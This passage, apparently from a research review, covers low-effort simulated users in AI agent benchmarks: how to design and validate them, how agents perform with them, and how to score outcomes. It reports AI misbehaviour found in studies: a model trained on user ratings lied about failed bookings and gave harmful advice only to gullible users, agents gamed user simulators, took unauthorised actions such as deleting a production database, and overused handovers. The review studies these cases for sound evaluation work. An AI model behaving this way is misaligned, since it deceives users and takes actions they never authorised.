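The best data for fitting the curve would come from errors planted at random points in real conversations. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command comes close. Refusals fell from 17% to 5% after 50 or more requests, so if every approval counts as a low-effort reply, the chance of such a reply starts at 83% and rises to 95%. The formula would then need a much higher starting level and a rise of about 0.03 per request instead of 0.5. Permission requests for a coding agent differ from a shop's questions,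 so these values can't simply replace the illustrative ones. But they suggest that real carelessness may begin earlier and grow more slowly than the curve assumes.

The study by M R and colleagues could supply data on when users leave. Its 76 participants gave 1,757 answers over six rounds each, so an analyst could separate differences between people from the effect of the question number. If someone labelled each answer as careful or low-effort, the analyst could also estimate the curve, at least for people describing pictures to an image generator. A mixture model could then estimate how many people belong to each effort class.

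Averaging over everyone who reached the sixth question would be misleading, because the people who reach it differ from those who don't. If careless users leave early, those who remain are more careful than average, and attention seems to decline less than it does. If careless users click through requests faster and so reach more of them, attention seems to decline more than it does. Estimating a separate starting level of attention for each user would reduce both errors.

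Developers can also easily mistake a user's reaction to one agent for a trait of the user. Zhou and colleagues studied this defect, among others, in simulated users whose profiles were built from transcripts of dissatisfied people. The profile describes the person as hard to please, so the simulated user keeps complaining even when a new agent does good work. The same could happen with low effort, because someone who wrote "whatever" after five pointless questions might have answered a sensible one properly. It is therefore better to estimate effort from the same person's conversations with several agents, if such data exist.

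### Deciding whether missing information ever arrives

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* guarantees that the agent eventually receives all the information the simulated user has to give. If the user tries to leave early, a module adds the remaining pieces to its message. A second model, the ending verifier, then checks whether the agent still has something to do and, if so, removes the marker that ends the conversation. Without the verifier, a customer could confirm a booking and end the conversation in the same message, before the agent had made the booking. The verifier corrects a quirk of the test, since a real agent could still make the booking after the customer had gone.

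Another model checks each finished conversation, and the program reruns any in which the user never gave a necessary detail. This makes the agent's failures easier to interpret, because missing information can't be the cause.

The guarantee also makes the test easier than real life. A careless person may never give a postcode, but this simulated user always does. An agent that doesn't ask clarifying questions still gets the missing details when the user tries to leave, although they may be late or garbled.

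Rerunning incomplete conversations had little effect in the original study, because only 37 of 1,230 were incomplete on the first attempt. In 18 of the 37, the checker missed information the user had given, for example by not matching "Wi-Fi" to "internet". In another ten, the user left out a detail that would have sounded unnatural to mention, such as a second choice of flight when the first was available. Even cooperative people leave out such details, so a simulator that has to mention everything is more thorough than they are. With a low-effort user designed to withhold information, the reruns would remove many more conversations, including the ones the developer wanted to study.

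A developer could instead set a rule for each piece of information. The customer might give an order number whenever the agent asks for it, state a colour preference only if the agent asks about colour and nothing else, and never mention their budget. Other information could take some persistence to get. If each request had a 50% chance of success, an agent that asked up to three times would get the information 87.5% of the time.

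The simulator should record which information the agent could have obtained and which the user would never have given. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't have learned the budget looks the same in the results as one that never asked about it. The record also shows which tasks no longer have a single correct ending and so need a different scoring method.

### Comparing the simulator with people

The developer should compare the simulator with people whose conversations played no part in setting its numbers. To compare whole populations, the developer can group descriptions of users' behaviour, as Mehri and colleagues did. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, had each simulator pursue the same goals, and sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. If P is the share of real users in each group, Q the share of simulated users, and M the average of the two, the gap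 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P ln(P/M).

The gap between two populations is zero when both are spread over the groups in the same way. Two sets of real users with similar coding goals had a gap of 0.028. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap between real and simulated users on coding, at 0.246. It rarely reproduced terse, businesslike or commanding users, and it produced too much friendliness, thanks and formal politeness. A low-effort simulated user who writes tersely could supply some of the missing behaviour.

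Mehri and colleagues also narrowed the gap by picking one of two models at random to play the user in each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced it to 0.226 on coding. Combining two models that behave alike didn't help, and one such pair did worse than its better member alone (0.346 against 0.297). A low-effort simulator that resembles few people by itself could therefore still make a simulated population more realistic, if it behaves differently from the other simulators and plays a suitable share of the users.

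A small gap doesn't show that the simulated users read as carelessly as real ones. Careless-responding indices from survey research can help check this if the developer adapts them to conversation.

| In a survey | In a transcript |
|---|---|
| Bogus items | Share of planted errors that the user accepts |
| Longest run of identical answers | Longest run of approvals |
| Skipped items | Share of the agent's questions left unanswered |
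| Attention lost partway | Difference between the first and second half of the conversation |
| Contradictory answers to similar questions | How much more often the user objects after an error |

The last of these is close to a measure that Zhou and colleagues use to compare real and simulated populations:

Δ = P(user objects | agent made an error) − P(user objects | no error).

Suppose a careful user objects to 90% of errors and 10% of correct steps, a difference (Δ) of 0.8. A user who reads half of the messages with the same care and approves the other half unread has a Δ of 0.4, and one who approves everything has a Δ of zero. A user who complains at random also has a Δ of zero, although counting approvals would make that user look attentive. The measure works only if the user can see the errors, so planted errors are better than hidden software faults.

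The developer knows which simulated users are low-effort, and so can test how well an index detects them without telling people to be careless, as survey researchers did. Suppose the agent in the worked specification asks six approval questions, with errors planted in the fourth, fifth and sixth. A low-effort user accepts at least one error 77% of the time, and an attentive user 6% of the time. If 10% of users are low-effort, 59% of those flagged for accepting an error are low-effort. The developer then has to measure the same index in real users. If they accept far more planted errors than the simulated users do, the specification makes its users too careful.

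People can also check a simulator's individual decisions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, annotators read conversations as if they were the user and judged whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the paper's ordinary simulator in 72 of 89 cases. The same test would be misleading for a low-effort simulator, because an annotator who reads carefully will notice errors that a careless user would miss. A better test would compare the simulator's decisions with those of users who don't expect an error.

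### Testing the checks

A check can also give a bad simulator a good score. To find out how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues introduced ten defects into simulated users. They gave a language model a profile of a real user and had it replay that user's session with an agent, once normally and once with a defect. They counted a set of checks as catching the defect if at least one of its measures reliably gave the defective version a lower score.

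Two of the user's defects, favouring a particular agent and remaining dissatisfied whatever the agent did, distorted comparisons between agents. The other eight were approving broken work, stopping too early, stating every requirement at the start, pursuing a different goal, forgetting requirements, writing in a different style, helping the agent debug its code, and switching languages.

The existing checks from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten defects, and those from VISTA detected five. None of the three sets detected the simulated user that favoured one agent. Zhou and colleagues' checks detected all ten, but the same team designed both the checks and the defects, so the checks might do less well on defects that someone else chose.

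The combined scores of the existing checks tended to be higher for users who approved broken work. In paired comparisons of normal and defective replays, the defective one had the higher combined score about two thirds of the time for SimulatorArena and VISTA, counting ties as half. A likely reason is that some measures treat satisfied users and smooth conversations as good signs. A user who never objects makes fewer complaints and corrections, whether or not the agent did the work.

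The measure of realism in *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) also can't detect when a simulator's prompt describes people wrongly. A language model judges whether each message is consistent with the profile, goal and background knowledge in that prompt. Lu, Shea and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable substitute for comparison with people, because those details come from real conversations or from experts. But a simulator told to be inattentive could get full marks by saying in every message that it wasn't paying attention.

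Stopping too early raised some measures of realism. The normal simulator talked for longer than real users did, so cutting it off brought its conversation length and mix of messages closer to theirs. SWE-Together detected the early stopping because it also measures how much of what the original user wanted comes up in the replay. An impatience rule could raise a realism score in the same way, even if the simulated users left for the wrong reasons.

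Zhou and colleagues' checks on whole populations were also unreliable when only some users were defective. One measure perfectly separated a normal population from one in which every user approved broken work, but none of these measures did better than chance when half of the users or fewer did so. Low-effort users would probably be a minority in most tests too, so a developer should check them separately as well as within the whole population.

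A low-effort simulator is sometimes meant to approve broken work, so the developer needs other defects to test the checks. The developer could build three deliberately faulty versions: one that writes tersely but reads everything, one that approves the final result as blindly as the steps towards it, and one that is equally careless at every question. Measuring message length would miss all three, but errors planted early, late and in the final result could expose each of them.

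The developer also needs to know how careless the simulator is before adding any low effort. Zhou and colleagues describe two normal replays of a session where the user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files and the other only wrote prompts for making them with another program, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". If a simulator already accepts 15% of planted errors, and the specification adds a 27% chance of approving without reading, it will accept 38% of the errors (1 − 0.85 × 0.73). Running the same test with the low-effort setting at zero shows how much of the final rate comes from the specification.

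## How agents cope with low-effort users and how to score them

Agents usually complete fewer tasks when simulated users write incomplete messages, but the drop ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Scoring is also harder when the user never says what they want.

### Terse and unfinished messages

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* tested five agents on 89 tasks from MultiWOZ and 157 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The MultiWOZ tasks involve restaurant, hotel, taxi and train bookings. Each agent attempted every task four times with each kind of user. The users who sent very brief or cut-off messages come closest to satisficing. Others digressed, lost their temper, or asked for services the agent couldn't provide. The table shows the share of MultiWOZ tasks completed.

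| Agent | Cooperative | Incomplete messages | Digressing | Impatient | Unavailable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 88.2% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 69.9% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 48.6% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 41.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6% | 14.7% | 9.8% | 26.7% | 16.9% |

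Across the five agents, incomplete messages lowered success by an average of 11.5 points on MultiWOZ but only 1.9 on τ-bench. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini's success hardly changed (45.5% to 45.4%), Llama's fell from 21.8% to 16.4%, and Qwen3-30B's rose slightly, probably by chance. Digressing users lowered success more, by an average of 14.4 points on MultiWOZ and 7.0 on τ-bench.

An agent that copes with two user habits separately may still fail when one user has both. GPT-4.1-mini's score on MultiWOZ fell 4.5 points when users sent incomplete messages and 3.4 when they digressed, but 16.6 when the same user did both.

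The researchers attribute the larger drop on MultiWOZ partly to invented tool parameters. To book a train, an agent has to send the booking tool named values, such as the day and the number of passengers. On MultiWOZ, agents have to look up the names each tool accepts, and they sometimes invent them instead. With incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini's invented names rose from 0.52 to 1.05 per conversation, and Llama's from 2.76 to 3.66. Agents rarely did this on τ-bench, where their instructions describe every tool in full. But invented names can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-4.1-mini invented slightly more of them with digressing users (1.16) and still completed slightly more tasks.

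Running out of steps seems to matter more. The benchmark stopped each agent after 30 steps and counted an unfinished task as a failure. When users sent incomplete messages, the share of MultiWOZ conversations that ended this way rose from 20% to 44% for Qwen3-30B and from 22% to 33% for Llama. Across the five agents, the share rose by about 10 points on average, close to the average drop in success, so most of the additional failures were probably unfinished tasks rather than wrong bookings. Raising the limit to 50 steps helped only partly. Qwen3-30B then completed 34.3% of tasks with incomplete messages, compared with 47.8% with cooperative users.

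The simulator eventually supplied every necessary fact, so these results don't show what agents do when a fact is never supplied, or when a user approves a mistake without reading.

Training agents on conversations with non-cooperative users helps. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations. When all of the conversations involved cooperative users, the model's average success rate across the five kinds of user was 78.8%. When 60% involved non-cooperative users, the average rose to 86.9%. Success with cooperative users also rose slightly, from 91.6% to 93.5%. Success with incomplete messages rose from 73.0% to 78.4%, and to 82.3% when the training data contained twice as many of them. About 60% of the average gain came from users who asked for something unavailable. The same simulator produced the users for training and testing, so the model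 may partly have learned patterns specific to that simulator.

### Newer agents

The five agents in the table use models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have appeared since. The evidence on 2026 models comes from different tests, none of which isolates the effect of low user effort.

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches for simulated users who make a particular agent fail. A language model reads conversations between the agent and a simulated user, then rewrites the user's description to exploit a weakness in the agent. The search keeps a new description only if the agent's success rate falls and the user still mostly pursues the assigned goal with the right facts. On tasks not used in the search, GPT-5.4's success rate fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 points.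 In customer service, it fell from 78.4% to 71.6% on retail tasks, from 86.7% to 76.7% on airline tasks, and from 81.5% to 56.2% on telecom tasks. All seven agents tested across four domains did worse, with a median drop of 22.9 points.

These drops are closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the search selects users for how much they lower the agent's success. The users it finds aren't necessarily low-effort. They lowered success more than the ready-made users from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* in all eight comparisons that Xie and colleagues made. The results therefore show that strong agents still have weaknesses with awkward users, but not how much a merely inattentive customer would lower their success.

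*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the user withholds information. Its 516 tasks take place in simulated everyday apps, and each depends on something only the user knows, such as which of two notes to attach to an email. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when it had these facts from the start, but only 12.8% when the user refused to provide any. With a user who answered relevant questions, it completed 41.8%, counting only runs in which it had asked for everything it needed. Much of the difficulty lies in asking, even when the user is willing to answer, since agents asked only 37 to 40% of the necessary questions in failed runs.

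Other tests also found that agents ask too little. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of desktop work, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did worst on tasks that required a clarifying question, mainly because they stuck with their first guess. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), 66.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on personalised phone tasks came from not clarifying enough. Agents with this habit would struggle with a user who opens with "return my order" and volunteers nothing more.

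The strongest recent models are much better at drawing out a missing fact, at least from a colleague. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) placed 18 models in small teams with a scripted teammate. When the teammate held the deciding fact without realising that it mattered, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 91 to 94 out of 100. When the teammate was upset and had withdrawn from the conversation, they scored 43 to 56. The scores cover only tasks that each model could solve alone with all the facts, so the failures come from how the models handled the teammate. A customer who reads little is more like the unaware teammate than the upset one, so customer-service agents built on these models may cope with low effort better than the 2025 results suggest.

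### When a question is worth asking

Asking too much is also a mistake, particularly with users who dislike questions. A question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve what the agent does next by more than the question costs. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* turns this principle into a procedure called REVOIR. The agent keeps several guesses about what the user wants, each weighted by how well it fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, it imagines the user's answer under every guess, updates the weights, and estimates how good its next action would then be. It asks if

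V_ask > V_act, with V_ask = E[value of acting after the answer] − C_question − C_answer,

where V_act is the expected value of acting immediately and the two costs represent the user's effort in reading and writing. In the experiments, a message costs nothing up to a set number of words, and the cost then rises to 1 at twice that number.

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that Mei Davis wants to return her water bottle and 30% sure that she wants to exchange it. If the right change is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7. If asking subtracts 0.1 in total and her answer would settle the matter, asking has a value of 0.9, so the agent should ask. If the agent were 95% sure, it should act immediately, because the expected value of acting would be 0.95.

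The calculation is easy to extend to a user who brushes questions off. If Mei dismisses the question with probability q and the agent then acts on its best guess,

V_ask = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.3q.

Asking is worth more than 0.7 as long as q is below two thirds. If the wrong change does as much harm as the right one does good, acting immediately is worth only 0.4, and asking is worthwhile until q reaches five sixths. An agent should therefore stop asking an inattentive user sooner when mistakes do less harm.

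When mistakes are serious, an agent also needs the option to stop. REVOIR lacks this option because it chooses only between asking and acting. If leaving Mei's order alone and explaining why is worth 0.5, an agent that has failed to get an answer should do that instead of making a guess worth 0.4.

The experiments with inattentive users involved ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. The simulated user had one version in mind and dismissed 20% of clarifying questions. When the agent's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR gave the best answers with both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR again did best with the larger model. With the smaller one, it scored within 0.004 of a variant that asks whatever most reduces uncertainty, while asking about half as many questions. At dismissal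 rates of up to 90%, tested only with the smaller model, answer quality held up for both REVOIR and the variant, while agents that reasoned step by step without weighing the value of a question gave visibly worse answers.

The user's answers made little difference in this test, which makes this robustness less impressive. With attentive users and the same word limits, REVOIR scored 0.537 out of 1 with the smaller model, compared with 0.495 when the model answered immediately. Even if every question had been wasted, the score might have dropped by only about 0.04. By contrast, an agent that picks the wrong change for Mei fails the whole task.

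REVOIR also asks fewer questions when it expects the user to correct mistakes. With the smaller model and attentive users, the average fell from 1.94 to 1.00 questions when users could make corrections. This is sensible if the user reads the answer but risky if the user approves anything, and the experiment did not include users who do that.

More reasoning did not make ordinary agents ask more questions. Agents using GPT-5.4-mini asked very few once their reasoning effort was set above "low".

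Developers also can't find out how an agent handles this decision by asking it. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared what 14 models reported about their own habits with what they did. The similarity was between 0.06 and 0.50 for when to ask the user, but reached 0.97 in one model for the use of decorative symbols.

### Four outcomes instead of one

τ-bench's exact-match scoring breaks down when the user never supplies a necessary fact. If Mei never reveals her preference, an agent that tells her both savings and then guesses that she wants the return gets full marks. One that leaves the order alone and explains why gets zero, so the scoring rewards guessing. Four outcomes give a fairer picture.

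| Outcome | Definition | Example with Mei |
|---|---|---|
| Correct completion | The agent makes the right change, and the user's messages or the company's records support it | She writes "whichever saves more", and the agent returns the bottle |
| Safe stop or handover | The agent makes no unsupported change, and explains what is missing or passes the case to a person | She answers "ok" twice, and the agent leaves the order alone and tells her what it still needs |
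| Unsupported guess | The agent makes a change that nothing supports, even if it turns out to be right | The agent takes "ok" to mean the return |
| Stall | The conversation ends with the task unfinished and no clear explanation | The agent repeats its question until it runs out of steps |

An ordinary mistake, such as exchanging the chair after Mei asked to return it, counts as an unsupported guess because nothing she said supports an exchange. A developer may want to count such mistakes separately, since better questions wouldn't prevent them.

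If the simulator records which facts the user has given, a program can check each change the agent makes against that record and the database. A user who says "whatever you think" permits the agent to choose between two shades of blue, but perhaps not to cancel a flight, so task designers should decide in advance which choices a user can delegate.

A safe stop also has to be useful. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a competent stop as one in which the agent names the unmet condition, says what is missing, and proposes a next step. The agent can ask for the missing information, make one limited check itself, or give a person what they need to take over. Replying "I'm unable to help with that" does no damage, but it would meet none of these requirements.

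To recognise safe stops, a program needs to check both the agent's actions and its final message. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the agent's tool calls for changes it should not have made, and used a language model to judge whether the final message declined the task or asked for clarification. Judging only the message would count some agents as stopping safely when they had already made an irreversible change, such as cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

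Success rates can hide many unsupported guesses. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 office tasks, and they reached the user's goal in 89.2% of runs. On the ambiguous tasks, they overstepped by acting instead of asking in 38.8% of runs. In 11.4% of all runs, the agent reached the goal but also did something the user had not authorised. Checking only the goal would have counted these runs as successes.

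*RealCLI* (2026) found an even larger gap in command-line work with a simulated user, where 91.0% of successful runs failed at least one check on matters such as authorisation, conflicting instructions and warnings about risk. Agents could also communicate well but do poor work. They passed every applicable communication check in 53.3% of the cases where the finished files broke a constraint the user had stated.

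A simulated user's rating doesn't reliably show whether the agent succeeded. In *PersonaCUABench*, fully successful tasks sometimes left users dissatisfied, and failed tasks could seem finished, either because the agent had correctly stopped or because it had misrepresented the result. A low-effort user would be an especially poor judge because they may not notice, for example, that the agent changed the wrong order.

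### Discouraging needless stops

An agent could avoid every unsupported guess by never doing anything. Liu and colleagues keep this strategy from scoring well by testing agents on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always holds back scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

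The same design would work for low-effort users. In one version of a task, the user gives the necessary fact when the agent asks clearly, and in the other they never give it. The agent earns credit for the pair if it completes the first version correctly and stops safely in the second.

Handovers need this kind of control because agents overuse them. In an early trial for *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, GPT-4.1-mini handed the customer over to a person in 17 of 240 conversations with cooperative users and 87 of 240 with impatient ones. A handover is the right ending in only eight of τ-bench's 165 tasks, so most of these handovers were probably avoidable. The researchers removed the option from their main experiments, which made success rates easier to compare but also meant that agents could no longer fail safely by handing over.

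Chen and colleagues add a check that the agent asked for every fact it needed, which catches lucky guesses. They don't penalise extra questions, because some are reasonable. With low-effort users, the number of questions is also worth reporting, since users may learn to stop reading if an agent asks about everything.

Combining the four outcomes into one score requires a judgement about how bad a guess is. Suppose one agent completes 70% of tasks, stops safely in 5%, guesses in 20% and stalls in 5%. A more cautious agent completes 62%, stops safely in 25%, guesses in 5% and stalls in 8%. On success alone, the first agent wins. If each completion earns one point, each guess costs c points, and the other outcomes count for nothing, the cautious agent wins as soon as

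62 − 5c > 70 − 20c,

or when c is above about 0.53. A shop that can easily reverse a wrong return may prefer the first agent, and an airline that can't restore a cancelled seat may prefer the second. Benchmarks should therefore publish all four shares, so that developers can apply their own costs.

Developers also have to make sure that the agent caused the failures. Xie and colleagues examined 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark that varies users' traits, and found that in 28.0% of them the simulated user made an error serious enough to affect the task. Developers should exclude or rerun conversations with such errors, unless the apparent error is the low-effort behaviour under test.

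### Averages hide small groups

Even a good measure can mislead if the benchmark reports only its average over all users. Suppose an agent succeeds with 80% of attentive users, 60% of satisficing users and 30% of careless ones, and these groups make up 85%, 12% and 3% of users. The shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for users of agents. The average is

0.85 × 80% + 0.12 × 60% + 0.03 × 30% = 76.1%.

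If the agent failed with every careless user, the average would fall by only 0.9 points, to 75.2%. An improvement of about one point with attentive users would offset that drop. Benchmarks should therefore report each group's success rate alongside the average.

Measuring the smallest group takes more conversations than developers might expect. For a success rate p and a 95% margin of error d, the number required is

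n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.1, n is about 81. If 3% of simulated users are careless, a developer who draws users at their natural rate needs about 2,700 conversations to get 81 with careless users.

A developer can measure small groups with fewer conversations by oversampling them and then weighting the results by each group's real share. For example, 300 conversations with attentive users, 100 with satisficing users and 100 with careless ones would estimate success with careless users to within about 9 points and the weighted average to within about 4. Drawing 500 conversations at the natural rate would yield about 15 careless users and a margin of error of 23 points for that group. Without weighting, the average success rate in the oversampled conversations would be 66% instead of 76%. Weighting also lets the developer recalculate the average for a different mix of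 users without running new tests.

Small samples can make differences between users look larger than they are. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 50% and 100% for different user personalities on the same customer-support task. The experiment had 19 conversations over five tasks, or about four per task, so a single failure could account for much of the difference.

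The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, but repeated attempts at one task are not. If each task is run m times and the results of those runs have a correlation of ρ, the required number of conversations grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, and the 81 careless conversations become about 203. Using 81 different tasks once each avoids the increase. Comparing two agents takes more conversations. A developer needs about 350 careless conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 40%.

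## Whether agent benchmarks should include low-effort users

Designers of agent benchmarks usually make simulated users cooperative on purpose, because this makes a failed conversation easier to interpret. The resulting score measures how the agent performs with people who read its messages. Several benchmarks from 2026 vary the user, but mostly in mood, clarity or personality rather than attention.

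### What benchmarks do now

In τ²-bench, both the agent and the simulated user have tools. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of test environments, calls this dual control. A low-effort user could say "done" without restarting a phone, but the benchmark keeps its users predictable. *T1-Bench* (2026) goes further and optimizes its simulated customer to complete tasks efficiently within a limited number of turns.

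Chen and colleagues gave each simulated user in AppWorld-UL a list of questions and answers. The language model playing the user decides whether the agent's question matches an entry. If it does, the user answers. Otherwise, the user says something like "Please decide it yourself". This makes conversations easier to reproduce and separates the simulator's mistakes from the agent's. The reply sounds like low effort, but the user gives it only when the question was unnecessary. Some tasks also require the agent to get approval, for example when a product's price has risen. The list contains the user's decision and any conditions, so the user never approves blindly.

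In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI system builds a customer-service agent from a company's records, and the agent then serves simulated customers. The best builder's agents passed 23.9% of these conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents an expert built with access to the answers. The paper lists the simulators' "simplified conversational behavior" among its limitations and describes a trade of realism for control.

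AgentWorld, by Agarwal and colleagues, gives each simulated user scores on five personality traits and turns the scores into written instructions. The users in its customer-support experiment were impatient, aggressive, anxious or analytical. None was defined by low conscientiousness, the trait probably closest to low effort. AgentWorld does have a failure category for users who don't carry out the agent's instructions.

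Other benchmarks vary what users say. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) tests agents with ideal and non-ideal users modelled on real conversations. *UserSWE* (2026) pairs coding agents with users who describe problems vaguely or suggest the wrong cause. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) changes the user's emotions while keeping the task and the success criteria the same.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took twelve measures of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to 15 models. Their robustness measures have the form

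R = min(success under changed conditions / success under normal conditions, 1).

The changed conditions are tool failures, altered data formats and reworded instructions. They don't include low user effort, but the same formula could measure its effect. An agent that completes 80% of tasks with attentive users and 60% with low-effort users would score 0.75 (60/80). Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures. An average can also hide harm that occurs mainly with a small group of users.

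### The case for including them

Real users do put little effort into checking agents' actions. Professional testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted, and many developers say they approve actions without close review.

Cooperative simulators also tend to overstate success. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4% of τ-bench conversations when leading language models played the user, compared with 63.6% with people. When two small models without special training played the user, the agent did about 15 points worse than it did with people. A simulator that lowers scores is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

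The argument from harm doesn't depend on average success. A confirmation request protects a user only if the user reads it. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong and irreversible action in 2% of conversations, attentive users catch 90% of these proposals, and low-effort users catch none. If 10% of users are low-effort, the share of conversations that end in harm is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%.

Low-effort users account for more than half of that harm, and a test with only attentive users would put the rate at 0.2%.

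Rabanser and colleagues cite two real incidents: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both show that agents can do serious damage, but neither involved a user carelessly approving an action, so they are weak evidence for testing with low-effort users in particular.

### What agents learn from simulated users

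Developers also train agents on conversations with simulated users, and an agent can learn to exploit whoever is rewarding it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of travelling.

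In another setting, the model played a therapist, and only some of the users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice. Even when only 2% of users were this gullible, the model learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice only to them. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but still steered users away from booking.

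The experiment involved no real users, and a gullible person is not the same as a careless one. The booking case is closer to low effort, because a customer who doesn't read the agent's messages is in much the same position as one who can't see the error. The experiment supports testing agents with low-effort users as a separate group, since misconduct towards 2% of users would barely change an average over all users. It also gives a reason not to train agents to win approval from users who approve anything.

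A reward based on the final state of the database removes the incentive to lie about a booking, but τ-bench's scoring ignores whether the customer consented. An agent trained on it with users who always say yes could learn to stop asking for consent. Impatient users may also push agents to stop asking. *τ-Emotion-Bench* describes a training method in which relying on the user unnecessarily can make the user dissatisfied and end the conversation.

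Later work found that agents exploit simulators in other ways. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", where an agent learns phrasings that get extra hints or favourable replies from one simulator. The agent's training reward keeps rising while its real ability declines. Before language-model agents, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) noted that dialogue systems tuned to one simulator often worked poorly with other simulators or with people.

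Developers could also accidentally choose an overly agreeable simulated user for training, because some measures of simulator quality give such users higher scores. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, every measure in the VISTA set almost always gave a higher score to a population of simulated users that approved broken work than to a normal one.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the choice of simulator matters to people. It compares copies of one small assistant trained identically except for the simulator. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user, and another had learned from real users' messages. In the study, 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn.

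| Comparison | Share won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played users, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against role-played users | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing model had no detectable benefit for people, although it raised the assistant's score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant scored only 72.9 when the learned simulator played the user.

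Suh and colleagues also tried role-played users with personas such as "Be Impatient". On WildBench, a test built from real conversations, an assistant trained with them beat one trained with real opening messages in 51.0% of comparisons, which is within chance. Telling a model to act impatient may therefore add little to training. But the study can't isolate the effect of low effort, because the learned simulator differed from the others in many ways. An assistant writing a blog post also can't make an irreversible change.

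*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) is closer to customer service. It used an automated search to write personas with varying traits, such as terseness and scepticism, and kept those whose conversations most resembled real ones. Agents trained with these personas were 23% more successful with live users than the default baselines. The search measured resemblance by 19 features of the users' messages, such as length and politeness, none of which shows whether a user has read the agent's reply.

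Phan and colleagues trained their simulator to show 13 difficult behaviours, including refusing to answer clarifying questions. When tested with nine unfamiliar simulators, agents trained with it averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. These results support training with more realistic users, but all nine test users were simulated.

The two studies with human participants make it likely that the choice of simulator affects how well a trained agent serves people, but neither shows that adding careless users would help.

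### Objections and replies

An agent can't be blamed for not knowing a fact that the user never gives. This is a good reason to score safe stops separately from failures, but it doesn't apply to most approvals that users give without reading. An agent that knows which flight the customer wants and proposes another has made a mistake, whether or not the customer notices. Scoring is difficult when the agent asks a fair question and the user wrongly answers "yes". A benchmark could count these cases against the agent only when the company's records contradict the answer.

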